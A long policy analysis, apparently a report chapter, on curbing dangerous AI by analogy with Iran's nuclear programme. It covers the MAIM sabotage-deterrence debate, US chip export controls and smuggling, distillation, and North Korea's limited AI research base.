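Critics objected that the deal's main limits would expire, that it did not cover missiles, and that lifting sanctions gave Iran money for armed groups abroad. These were weaknesses, but longer limits would have required offering Iran more or threatening it with something worse.

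The negotiators also found a way around the Security Council veto. The Council lifted its sanctions, but any state in the deal could complain that Iran was seriously violating it. The sanctions would then return after thirty days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Under this arrangement, called snapback, Russia and China could not protect Iran by themselves. An AI agreement could copy it, but only if the Council had first agreed on sanctions to restore.

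### From the American exit to war

President Trump took the United States out of the deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. He did not need Congress's consent, because the deal was a political commitment that the Senate had never ratified. Iran kept to the limits for another year and then exceeded them one after another. By April 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 per cent, and in 2024 the American secretary of state put its breakout time at one or two weeks.

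On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, and Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the plant on 13 June, but Israel started bombing Iran that day, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The United States soon joined in and dropped its largest conventional bombs on the deeply buried plant at Fordow. In twelve days the two countries destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating, according to Murphy's *Explainer-The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme* (2026). They argued that Iran was getting too close to a bomb. The IAEA said it had no credible indication of a coordinated weapons programme, and neither attacker presented intelligence that Iran had decided to build a weapon, according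 to the Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program*.

Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback of UN sanctions in August 2025, shortly before their right to do so expired, and the sanctions returned in late September. Russia and China could not block this under the voting rules, but they declared it invalid. China is by far the largest buyer of Iranian oil, so its refusal to apply the sanctions weakens them considerably.

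On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, while it was still holding nuclear talks with the United States, according to Al Jazeera's *US, Israel bomb Iran* (2026). The strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and at targets in five Arab states, Just Security reports. The attackers said they wanted to change the regime as well as hit the nuclear and missile programmes, according to the House of Commons Library's *Israel/US-Iran conflict 2026* (2026). A ceasefire in April did not last.

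Some members of Congress asked why the new war was necessary, since Trump had said the 2025 strikes "completely and totally obliterated" Iran's main enrichment sites. Others supported it because Iran had tried to rebuild, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Military Operations Against Iran’s Missile and Nuclear Programs* (2026). In October Vice President JD Vance said the war would end only if Iran made a "meaningful" cut in its enrichment capacity. By November Trump was saying no nuclear deal was needed, and Iranian officials were refusing to send their enriched uranium abroad, according to International Business Times' *UN Nuclear Watchdog Cannot Verify Iran's Underground Nuclear Plant* (2026).

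### What inspectors can no longer see

Until the 2025 strikes, IAEA inspectors had access to all of Iran's declared nuclear sites. They estimate that when the bombing began, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent, enough for ten bombs if enriched further. They have not returned to any of the bombed sites. The IAEA cannot establish how much of the uranium remains, what form it is in or where it is, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026).

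The IAEA believes that about half of the uranium was in tunnels at Isfahan. Iran has been collapsing tunnels and mining entrances to seal its uranium in, according to a CNN report summarised in *Iran seals uranium stockpiles, complicating US transfer plans* (Crissy, 2026). This makes the uranium harder to seize or destroy, and could help Iran claim that it cannot reach the material either. The IAEA also does not know exactly where the new Isfahan enrichment plant is, or whether it contains any nuclear material.

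In the three months before the IAEA board met in November 2026, inspectors visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr. EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026) reports that Iran justified the limits by citing security concerns and an American offer of rewards for nuclear information. This is a convenient excuse, but a government does have a reason to stop declaring sites after foreign air forces have bombed the ones it declared. Data centre inspections would carry the same risk if rival states could use the findings to choose targets.

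After the June 2025 strikes, American intelligence agencies estimated that Iran would need about nine months to a year to build a bomb, according to a Reuters story in Mahoning Matters. Aaj News' *US intelligence* reported that the estimate was unchanged in May 2026, after the heaviest fighting of the new war. The 2015 deal had kept Iran at least a year away from having enough uranium for a bomb, let alone building one, and inspectors were there to confirm it.

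Supporters of the strikes can fairly answer that the deal was dead by 2025. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington institute that opposed the deal, argues in *Iran's Nuclear Enrichment Progress* that the strikes set Iran back more than diplomacy did. It says Iran has no working enrichment plant for the first time since 2006, which is probably true, although nobody has inspected the plant at Isfahan. The Arms Control Association argues instead, in *The U.S. War on Iran*, that Iran will come out of the war with its expertise and probably the key materials for a bomb.

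### What earlier attacks achieved

In *Attacking the Atom* (2011), Sarah Kreps and Matthew Fuhrmann examined 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007 and concluded that peacetime attacks delayed the target's programme, though not by much. Wartime attacks were less effective, because many missed or the attackers did not know where the important sites were. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* describes how American aircraft left some Iraqi nuclear plants untouched in 1991, partly because the United States did not know about them.

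There is little peacetime evidence. Before 2025 it consisted of two Israeli raids, on Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 and on a reactor in Syria in 2007.

France had supplied the Osirak reactor for civilian research, and it was under IAEA safeguards. Iraq intended to learn from it and did not plan to make plutonium for weapons there, according to Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who drew on new Iraqi sources. Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* found that the Israeli attack triggered a secret weapons programme that had not existed before. Saddam Hussein increased the scientists and money at Iraq's main nuclear site tenfold, the Modern War Institute reports. Without the reactor, Iraq had to enrich uranium, which took longer but was easier to hide. Inspectors missed this programme, which came close to producing a bomb before the 1991 Gulf War.

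Amos Yadlin, a former head of Israeli military intelligence who flew in the Osirak raid, defends the attacks on the Iraqi and Syrian reactors in INSS's *The Begin Doctrine*. He argues that neither country got a bomb, and that the delays lasted much longer than rebuilding a reactor would have taken because wars and other crises intervened. Islamic State later captured the site of the Syrian reactor, which would have been extremely dangerous had the reactor still been there. The argument is strong for Syria, since there is no good evidence that it restarted its programme. For Iraq, Yadlin credits the raid with a delay that Saddam Hussein largely caused himself by invading Kuwait. Still, if an attack delays a programme by a few years, something else may end it in that time.

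The target's progress probably matters most. In *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a 2011 Belfer Center policy brief, Braut-Hegghammer suggests that a state with a rudimentary programme may find rebuilding too expensive and give up. A state that can already make bomb material can rebuild faster, and the attack gives it another reason to want a deterrent. Braut-Hegghammer warned that bombing Iran could lead it to acquire a weapon sooner. Iran had not tested one by December 2026, but it has more to gain from a bomb now than before the strikes.

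Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012), in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, also doubted that bombing Iran would work, because Iran had many sites, might have secret ones, and had the skilled people to rebuild. In 2025 the attackers did better against the known plants than this would suggest, but the missing uranium is the kind of problem Fuhrmann and Kreps had in mind.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

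*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) applies the idea of preventive attack to AI. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the AI data company Scale AI at the time.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence might be able to dominate every other state, even those with nuclear weapons. Its rivals could not rely on a promise to use the system peacefully, so they would sabotage the project before it was finished. Every government can foresee this, so each has reason not to seek sole control. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers hold back because an attack would bring devastating retaliation. They think MAIM already describes the situation of the leading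 AI powers. Because it does not depend on consent, it would also apply to a state that refused every treaty.

Nuclear powers threaten to retaliate after an attack, but under MAIM a state would strike first to stop an AI project before it succeeds. Replying to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) compare this with American efforts to pre-empt Iran's nuclear programme.

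Under the proposal, a government would begin with spying and covert interference, then escalate to open cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centres. If those failed, it could threaten targets unrelated to AI. Each step would give the other side a chance to stop. Hendrycks and colleagues also want governments to tell each other which projects would provoke an attack, and to build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

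Deterrence by sabotage works only if rivals can recognise a dangerous AI project in time, stop it, and avoid starting a major war by doing so, and critics doubt all three conditions.

### Recognising a dangerous project

Hendrycks and Khoja point out that frontier data centres are so large and give off so much heat that a government cannot easily hide them underground, and that security at most AI laboratories is weak enough for foreign spies to follow their work. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, reply that developers might spread training across many smaller sites. Even a government that could watch every site might not be able to tell how dangerous the AI inside was.

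Wildeford and Delaney also question whether any state would get far enough ahead to scare others into attacking. They estimated that China was about six months behind the United States in 2025 and thought it could probably steal American models. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that if AI systems took over AI research entirely, progress could become so fast that a lead of a few months would be decisive. They call this an intelligence recursion and use it as their main example of a red line that should provoke sabotage.

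Companies will probably approach that line gradually, giving AI systems a larger share of the research each month, so that no particular day clearly justifies an attack. MIRI also fears that a recursion might be over before anyone could respond, though Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections have it lasting months to years. They also argue that a threat can work without an exact red line. The United States has never specified how damaging a cyberattack would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, yet no one has shut down the American power grid. But governments have little reason to shut down that grid in peacetime, whereas most leading AI companies are planning for a recursion, as Hendrycks and Khoja note.

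Striking earlier would be easier but harder to justify. Kreps and Fuhrmann found that the attacks that delayed nuclear programmes came well before the threat was imminent, when an attacker's case under international law is weakest. MIRI would accept this drawback and proposes moving the red line back to the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres, which outsiders can monitor. A line that early would also restrict a lot of harmless AI work.

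Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage will persuade states to open their data centres to inspection. MIRI calls this circular, because a government needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat. Iran's experience is discouraging, since the attacks ended inspections that were already taking place.

### Stopping it

MIRI's main objection is that sabotage delays a project without ending it. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice tampering and could go back to an earlier copy. They could also turn off the power before an attack spread to all their chips. In war games described in MIRI's essay, the United States and China often sabotaged each other covertly, and both kept developing AI, though more slowly.

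Sabotage alone would have to work almost every time to deter a government that values being first to superintelligence far above the project's cost. Suppose the government values being first at *V*, the project costs *C*, and sabotage makes the project fail with probability *q*. The government expects to gain from going ahead if (1 − *q*)*V* > *C*, so sabotage deters it only if *q* is at least 1 − *C*/*V*. If success is worth a hundred times the cost, sabotage has to work 99 per cent of the time. If it worked only half the time, the attackers would also have to threaten a penalty of at least 49 times the project's cost. No data centre is worth that much to its owner, so they would have to threaten something else, such as the country's wider economy or armed forces.

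The calculation assumes that the government cares only about average outcomes. A cautious government might give up sooner to avoid losing a huge investment, but one that believed its rival would otherwise finish first might accept much worse odds. In a related criticism quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, RAND researchers argued that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it might as well try.

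Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it does not stop a determined state. Protecting data centres against attack would take money and time away from research. They also note that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI chips for months or years. Iran was less exposed to this kind of blockade because it could build its own centrifuges. But a trained model is even easier to keep safe from an attack than enriched uranium, because a copy fits on a few hard drives.

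### Keeping the conflict small

Wildeford and Delaney consider escalation the biggest problem with MAIM. In 2018 the United States declared that it might answer a damaging enough cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might therefore prefer the risk of American superintelligence to the risk of nuclear war, and if the Americans expected this, they would not take a Chinese threat of sabotage seriously. The United States could also reject MAIM by hardening its data centres and promising massive retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney consider that risky too, but not obviously riskier than a version of MAIM that lacks clear red lines.

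Past attacks on nuclear programmes partly support both sides. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, found that fear of retaliation did not stop states that felt seriously threatened. But they studied attacks on countries without nuclear weapons. Governments have been much more careful with nuclear-armed rivals. The Soviet Union seriously considered striking China's nuclear sites in 1969, five years after China's first test, but did not.

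Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the danger comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. A government that saw a rival about to dominate it would consider attacking anyway, and early warnings and small first steps would at least give both sides time to talk. They expect that governments will come to see a bid for superintelligence as an act of war. That would be a large change, since most governments now treat AI training as ordinary business and an attack on a data centre as outrageous.

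In Iran, the attacks escalated from covert sabotage in about 2010 to twelve days of bombing in 2025 and a much longer war in 2026. Israel and Iran had other reasons to fight, so sabotage alone does not explain the fighting. But the United States and China also have other disputes, so sabotage between them could escalate too, and both have nuclear weapons.

MAIM has moved closer to arms control as its supporters have answered these objections. Hendrycks and Khoja say that a minimal version needs no new treaty but that more stable versions would include verification and enforcement. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats mutual threats of sabotage as a possible default if governments agree on nothing better. It cites the 1972 treaty that limited US and Soviet missile defences so that each side would remain vulnerable to the other. AI powers could similarly agree not to bury or fortify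 their data centres. States can also use force to uphold a treaty. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, wrote in 2023 that countries in an AI moratorium should be willing to bomb a data centre that violated it, and one of the draft agreements on superintelligence also authorises force.

### Why rogue states get different treatment

Hendrycks and colleagues intend MAIM for the major AI powers. To counter terrorists and rogue states, they propose restricting access to advanced chips and the parameters of dangerous models, much as governments restrict access to the materials for nuclear weapons.

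Withholding chips makes more sense than sabotage against a country like North Korea. Sabotage works best against a large, expensive project, and a government that runs a stolen model for cyberattacks may not have one. An open attack on North Korean territory would also risk nuclear retaliation. Withholding chips avoids that risk and does not require anyone to judge how capable a secret project has become. But smuggled chips work as well as legal ones, so the countries that make chips would have to keep control of them after sale.

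## Export controls on AI chips

A few governments can keep AI chips from almost any country, because very few companies know how to make them. They do it with export controls, national rules that require permission to sell listed goods or technology abroad. Since October 2022 the United States has used these controls to keep the best AI chips out of China, with help from the Netherlands and Japan, though none of the three countries is required to do this by a treaty.

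### Who makes an AI chip

Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the world's AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them by printing the circuits onto discs of silicon. Lithography machines print the circuits by projecting patterns of light, and the finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only company that makes EUV machines. The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that deliver data fast enough to keep it running.

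| Stage | Leading companies | Approximate share in 2025 | Governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia | Well over half of all AI computing capacity sold | United States |
| Fabrication | TSMC | 70% of contract chipmaking, and nearly all of the best AI chips | Taiwan |
| Lithography | ASML | 100% of EUV machines | Netherlands |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Over half for SK Hynix, about a fifth each for the others | South Korea, United States |

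American and Japanese firms make most of the other machines in a chip factory, and the German company Zeiss makes the mirrors inside ASML's machines. So six governments control nearly all the critical parts of the supply chain: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea, Japan and Germany. They could act as a supplier coalition, a small group of countries that can jointly withhold an input no one else can make.

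Some restrictions don't need all six. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan can together stop a country from building an advanced chip factory, because they supply nearly all the equipment that has no substitute. Stopping it from buying finished chips and memory also requires cooperation from Taiwan and South Korea.

The United States has tried to control chip exports with fewer partners. Its foreign direct product rule applies American controls to goods made abroad with American technology or equipment, including nearly every advanced chip. TSMC complies because it could not run its factories for long without American machines and spare parts. But American officials cannot search a warehouse in Malaysia, so they also need help from countries that make neither advanced chips nor the equipment to produce them.

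### Earlier supplier coalitions

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies withheld military and dual-use technology from the Soviet bloc through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. CoCom started work in 1950 without a treaty and grew to 17 members. Members kept common lists of restricted goods, and any member could block another's request for an exception. Companies still broke the rules. In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold the Soviet Union equipment for making quieter submarine propellers, and the sale stayed secret for years. Soviet computers fell far behind Western ones, though central planning would have held them back anyway.

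CoCom closed in 1994, after the Soviet Union collapsed. Russia belongs to CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, and can block additions to the control lists. This is one reason the United States negotiated its chip controls directly with the Netherlands and Japan.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group began in 1975 in response to India's nuclear test, and its 48 members include China and Russia. They promise not to sell listed nuclear goods to most countries unless those countries accept safeguards, but the promise is not legally binding. In 2008 the members made an exception for India, which had never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, largely because the United States wanted to trade with it.

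The chip controls resemble CoCom because they are meant to hold back a rival power. A coalition to keep dangerous AI from spreading to any country would have to look more like the Nuclear Suppliers Group, with China among the suppliers. It would have one advantage over both groups, because only one company makes EUV machines, while many countries could make machine tools or reactor parts.

### The controls from 2022 to early 2026

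According to BIS, the US Commerce Department bureau that runs the controls, the October 2022 rules and the revisions a year later were meant to restrict China's ability to buy and make advanced chips. The 2022 rules restricted chips that both calculated fast and exchanged data quickly with other chips. Nvidia slowed the connections on its chips and kept selling them in China. In October 2023 the United States dropped the connection-speed test, and Nvidia designed the H20, which calculated more slowly. A treaty that defined forbidden hardware by its performance would encourage the same sort of redesign.

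The Dutch government had never allowed ASML to ship an EUV machine to China. In 2023 the Netherlands and Japan agreed to restrict some less advanced equipment as well. Japan's rules took effect in July and the Dutch rules in September, which gave Chinese companies months to stock up. They could still buy many older machines afterwards.

In December 2024 the United States added high-bandwidth memory to its list of controlled exports and claimed authority over more foreign-made equipment, as Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) explains. It also put 140 companies and other organisations on a trade blacklist, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules*. The controls had not stopped TSMC from unknowingly making large numbers of processors for Huawei, China's main designer of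 AI chips, through another customer. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) therefore set out checks that chipmakers must carry out on the companies whose designs they produce.

The Trump administration then changed direction several times. It declined to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, issued late in Biden's term, which would have required licences for chip exports to most of the world. It blocked sales of the H20 in April 2025 and allowed them again in July, but China then restricted H20 imports. In December 2025 Trump approved sales of the much stronger H200. *Regulations and implications of selling Nvidia's H200 chips* describes the conditions, which included a 25 per cent levy and a cap on volume. The Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated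 that they allowed sales of up to a million chips. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that only about 40,000 had reached mainland China by November 2026.

These reversals make the controls look as much like trade bargaining as security policy. That matters for allies as well as China, because a Dutch or Japanese government that has given up sales may wonder whether the United States will keep the same rule next year.

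### The rule of November 2026

On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, the administration tightened the controls again. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, although the Commerce Department issued it. The rule followed news reports that Commerce had failed to curb smuggling, according to The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026).

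The rule mainly concerns Chinese companies that rent chips in other countries. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. An Nvidia H100 scores about 1,980 × 8, or nearly 16,000, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. Training often uses 16-bit numbers, which an H100 handles about half as fast as 8-bit ones. At 40 per cent of their 16-bit speed, 760 H100s would take about a year to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, the highest threshold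 in the treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed.

Operators cannot avoid the limit by spreading a customer's work over several linked sites, because the rule counts those sites together. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. Online retailers and social media companies can still rent chips for their recommendation systems. The rule formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its controls on exporting the parameters of some AI models. A government that wanted to stop dangerous models from spreading would probably want to restore those controls.

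### Smuggled and rented chips

Nobody knows how many restricted chips have reached China. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates in *Diversion and resale* (2026) that smugglers had brought in chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, about a third of China's AI computing capacity. The estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI estimated this number in two ways. It added up the chips that indictments and journalists describe as diverted or missing, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted the total for false allegations and undetected smuggling. It also multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by the volume each seemed to handle. The results roughly agreed, at 530,000 and 700,000. However, both depend on guesses about how much smuggling stays hidden, and they rely partly on the same news reports.

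Customs records are also consistent with smuggling through Malaysia. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smugglers generally rely on intermediaries in countries that face fewer restrictions, which C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, blames on gaps in coordination and enforcement between jurisdictions. Reselling the chips inside China is legal, so the United States can do little to enforce its controls once the chips are there.

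Prosecutions have increased. American prosecutors charged eleven people in four cases between November 2025 and October 2026, over about $974 million of chips and servers (Dennis, 2026, *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*). The largest case involves servers made by Super Micro, an American company. Prosecutors allege that a firm in Southeast Asia bought $2.5 billion worth of the servers and that at least $510 million worth went on to China. A contractor pleaded guilty to four counts in October (AsiaOne, 2026, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). A Super Micro co-founder denies the charges against him (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*).

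Before the new rule, renting chips was a simpler and generally legal option. Megaspeed, a Singapore company with close ties to China, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips and rented many of them to Chinese companies such as Alibaba. When Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025, it could not find about 50,000 chips. Nvidia later said it had located substantially all of them, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. On 8 December 2026 the Justice Department unsealed an indictment alleging that a Chinese executive had diverted servers to China on Megaspeed's behalf, according to PBS News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026).

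Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of the AI computing power available to China. If that is right, China got nearly as much computing power by getting around the controls as it did from sources they left alone. The November rule could stop much of the renting, since a data centre is hard to hide and its owner usually wants to keep buying from Nvidia. Smuggling will be harder to stop unless governments can check where chips are after the sale, which one of the draft treaties on superintelligence would require.

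### What China can make itself

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made about 800,000 AI chips in 2025 and will make about 1.5 million in 2026, against 5.9 million from Nvidia. Huawei's chips are also much weaker, so its 2026 output comes to 880,000 H100-equivalents of computing capacity, less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's 23 million.

Huawei's production of AI chips overstates what China can make alone, because Huawei has relied on foreign parts. A teardown of its best chip of 2025 found processors made by TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei had stockpiled and smuggled such parts, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. With only Chinese memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. SMIC, the Chinese company that makes Huawei's processors, has no extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, and will probably fit about half as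 many transistors as TSMC into the same area for the rest of the decade.

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimated the computing capacity of one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They identified the cooling units in satellite images, worked out how much heat these could remove, and from this estimated that the buildings could run the equivalent of 81,000 H100 chips, with a range from 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. They found only two other Chinese sites that probably match or slightly exceed Horinger.

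An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second with 16-bit numbers. At 40 per cent of that speed, Horinger would pass 10²⁵ FLOP in less than four days, even though it has only seven per cent of the computing power of the world's largest data centre. At a quarter of that efficiency, it would take about two weeks. The export controls have kept China well behind the United States, but not below the limits in any of the treaty proposals. Keeping China below those limits would require its consent.

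### Distillation

A company that is short of chips can save computation by distilling a stronger model, which means sending it many questions, collecting its answers and training another model to imitate them. This avoids much expensive trial and error. The company still needs chips and a reasonably good model to start from, and imitation alone is unlikely to produce a model much better than the one it copies.

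In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. In talks that July, Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique, Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Their account seems more likely, since those companies also have skilled researchers and many smuggled and rented chips.

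American AI companies can screen customers and look for suspicious patterns of use, but they cannot stop distillation completely, because a question asked to train a model may look like any other. Distillation also works on open-weight models, which a state can run on its own computers without the developer seeing its queries. A treaty that limited only chips would still let a state distill any model that others sold or published.

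### Do the controls buy time?

Supporters say the controls preserve an American lead, which the United States could use to make AI safer or to negotiate from strength. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues against relaxing them. It calculates that exporting three million H200s to China in 2026 would give the country more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

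A rough formula gives the delay that a shortage of chips might cause. Suppose a country has a fraction *f* of its rival's computing power, and better algorithms divide the computation needed for a given capability by *g* each year. If the country can use the same algorithms, it reaches that capability about ln(1/*f*)/ln(*g*) years after its rival. With *f* at 7 per cent and *g* at 3, the delay is about 2.4 years. It would be shorter if the country were also adding chips.

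The real delay has been much shorter. In *AI*, a commentary on the November measures, Parekh (2026) puts the American lead before them at three to six months. Smuggling, renting and distillation probably explain much of the difference. American companies also use a large share of their chips to serve customers, so China's best developers may have been closer in the number of chips available for training. Still, a few months is not much time to negotiate a treaty, and governments have mostly not used it for that.

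Critics reply that the controls are creating the rival industry they were supposed to prevent. Nvidia's share of China's market for AI servers fell from about 95 per cent in 2022 to 55 per cent in 2025, while Chinese chipmakers' share rose to 41 per cent (Mills, *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling*, 2026). Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes how developers already run popular models on Chinese chips and are starting to train models on them. In 2025 a Huawei executive said that Chinese chip companies had largely overcome the American restrictions (Geopolitechs, *Huawei Executive*).

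The executive's claim does not fit Huawei's output, but the critics are right that the chip controls send Huawei customers. A Chinese company that may lose access to Nvidia at any time has a strong reason to learn to use Huawei's chips. But China had been subsidising its chip industry for years before 2022, and it restricted the H20 when the United States was willing to sell it, so it would probably have built its own industry anyway, though with less urgency. The equipment and memory controls limit what Huawei can make for its new customers. For anyone worried about a rival supply chain, the equipment controls look better than the chip controls.

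The controls may also make a treaty harder to reach. After the November rule, China's foreign ministry accused the United States of abusing export controls and promised countermeasures, according to *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026). China can retaliate because it dominates the processing of rare earths, metals needed for many electronic goods. It announced sweeping restrictions on rare earths in October 2025 and suspended them weeks later as part of a trade truce. After four years of controls intended to keep China behind, its leaders could easily suspect that a treaty capping AI chips had the same purpose.

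But Trump and Xi met that week and discussed AI. The controls also give the United States something to offer, since it could sell China more chips for permitted uses in return for inspections. I find the damage to diplomacy harder to judge than the effect on chips, because the two governments had many other reasons to distrust each other. The damage would probably be smaller if the United States stopped changing the rules around the time of summits and said what China would have to do to get the controls lifted.

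### Keeping chips from poorer states

China can respond to the controls with its own designers, factories, engineers and huge domestic market, all of which a poor country lacks. A leading chip factory costs around $20 billion, which is more than half of North Korea's yearly national income as estimated by South Korea's central bank, and the money would be useless without chipmaking machines. A restriction that leaves China with inferior chips could therefore leave a poor state with only the chips it can smuggle, rent or get from a patron.

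China's decision to sell or refuse AI chips to other states is extremely important. For now it has a commercial reason to refuse. Huawei has shelved plans to sell its AI chips abroad because it cannot meet demand at home, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026). The shortage will offer less protection as Chinese production grows, and even now it does not rule out sales to small customers, who need few chips. One per cent of Huawei's output for 2026 would be about 8,800 H100-equivalents. Running at 40 per cent of their 16-bit speed, these could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about a month. A model trained with that much computation would be well behind the frontier in 2026, but the computation needed for any given capability keeps falling.

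A ban on chip sales would hold only if China chose not to sell and policed its own grey market. It has some reason to do so, since a neighbour with dangerous AI could threaten China too. But its record in the Nuclear Suppliers Group is mixed. After joining in 2004, it kept building reactors for Pakistan, which does not accept safeguards on all its nuclear sites, and argued that an earlier agreement covered them. Those reactors are large, fixed and under inspection. An exception for chip sales to a friendly government would be much harder to contain, because the buyer could move the chips, rent them out or resell them.

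## North Korea's AI programme

North Korea's hackers already use AI systems built by foreign companies, so the government may not need to build a dangerous system in order to use one. Otherwise, North Korea should be one of the easier countries to keep away from advanced AI. It cannot make the necessary chips, UN sanctions forbid anyone to sell them to it, and its own AI research is small by every public measure.

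Outsiders study North Korea's AI programme from a distance. Their most reliable evidence comes from academic papers, which are public, and from AI companies, which can see what their own users do. Claims from South Korean intelligence are harder to check, and announcements in North Korean state media prove very little.

### Institutes and universities

The government founded an Artificial Intelligence Research Institute in 2013, and it now belongs to the Ministry of Information Industry, according to *North Korea’s Artificial Intelligence Research* in 38 North, an American publication that specialises in North Korea. Kim Il Sung University opened a centre for advanced technology in 2014, and many universities have started AI courses since 2018.

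The army and the intelligence services are also interested in AI. 38 North's *North Korea’s Integration of AI Across Cyber, Economic, and Military Domains* describes a new AI unit, Research Center 227, which belongs to military intelligence and is apparently near the universities that train the country's hackers. According to the South Korean newspaper Financial News (2026), South Korea's intelligence service told lawmakers in October 2026 that North Korea had set up a body to oversee AI for defence. One of the lawmakers passed this on to reporters, so the public cannot check it.

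38 North's *North Korea's International Network for Artificial Intelligence Research* searched a database of peer-reviewed papers for about 800 AI terms. North Korean researchers published 161 of the matching papers between 2017 and 2023, out of more than 2.5 million worldwide. North Korea ranked 145th, tied with Togo, and China ranked first with about 860,000 papers.

The count of 161 papers leaves out North Korea's own journals, and a secret weapons laboratory would not publish at all. But the search terms included general statistical methods, so some of the papers are hardly about AI. The count is nearly useless as a measure of secret projects. It is better evidence about the supply of trained people, since secret projects have to recruit from the same few universities.

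About 70 of the papers had Chinese co-authors, although Security Council Resolution 2321 had restricted scientific cooperation with North Korea in 2016. Some of this work may have been lawful. One paper from 2017, on controlling the motors of industrial robots, probably came from a project that began before the resolution. 38 North found no sign that the joint research had direct military uses. The papers list their authors and universities, so China could police this part of the sanctions more easily than almost any other.

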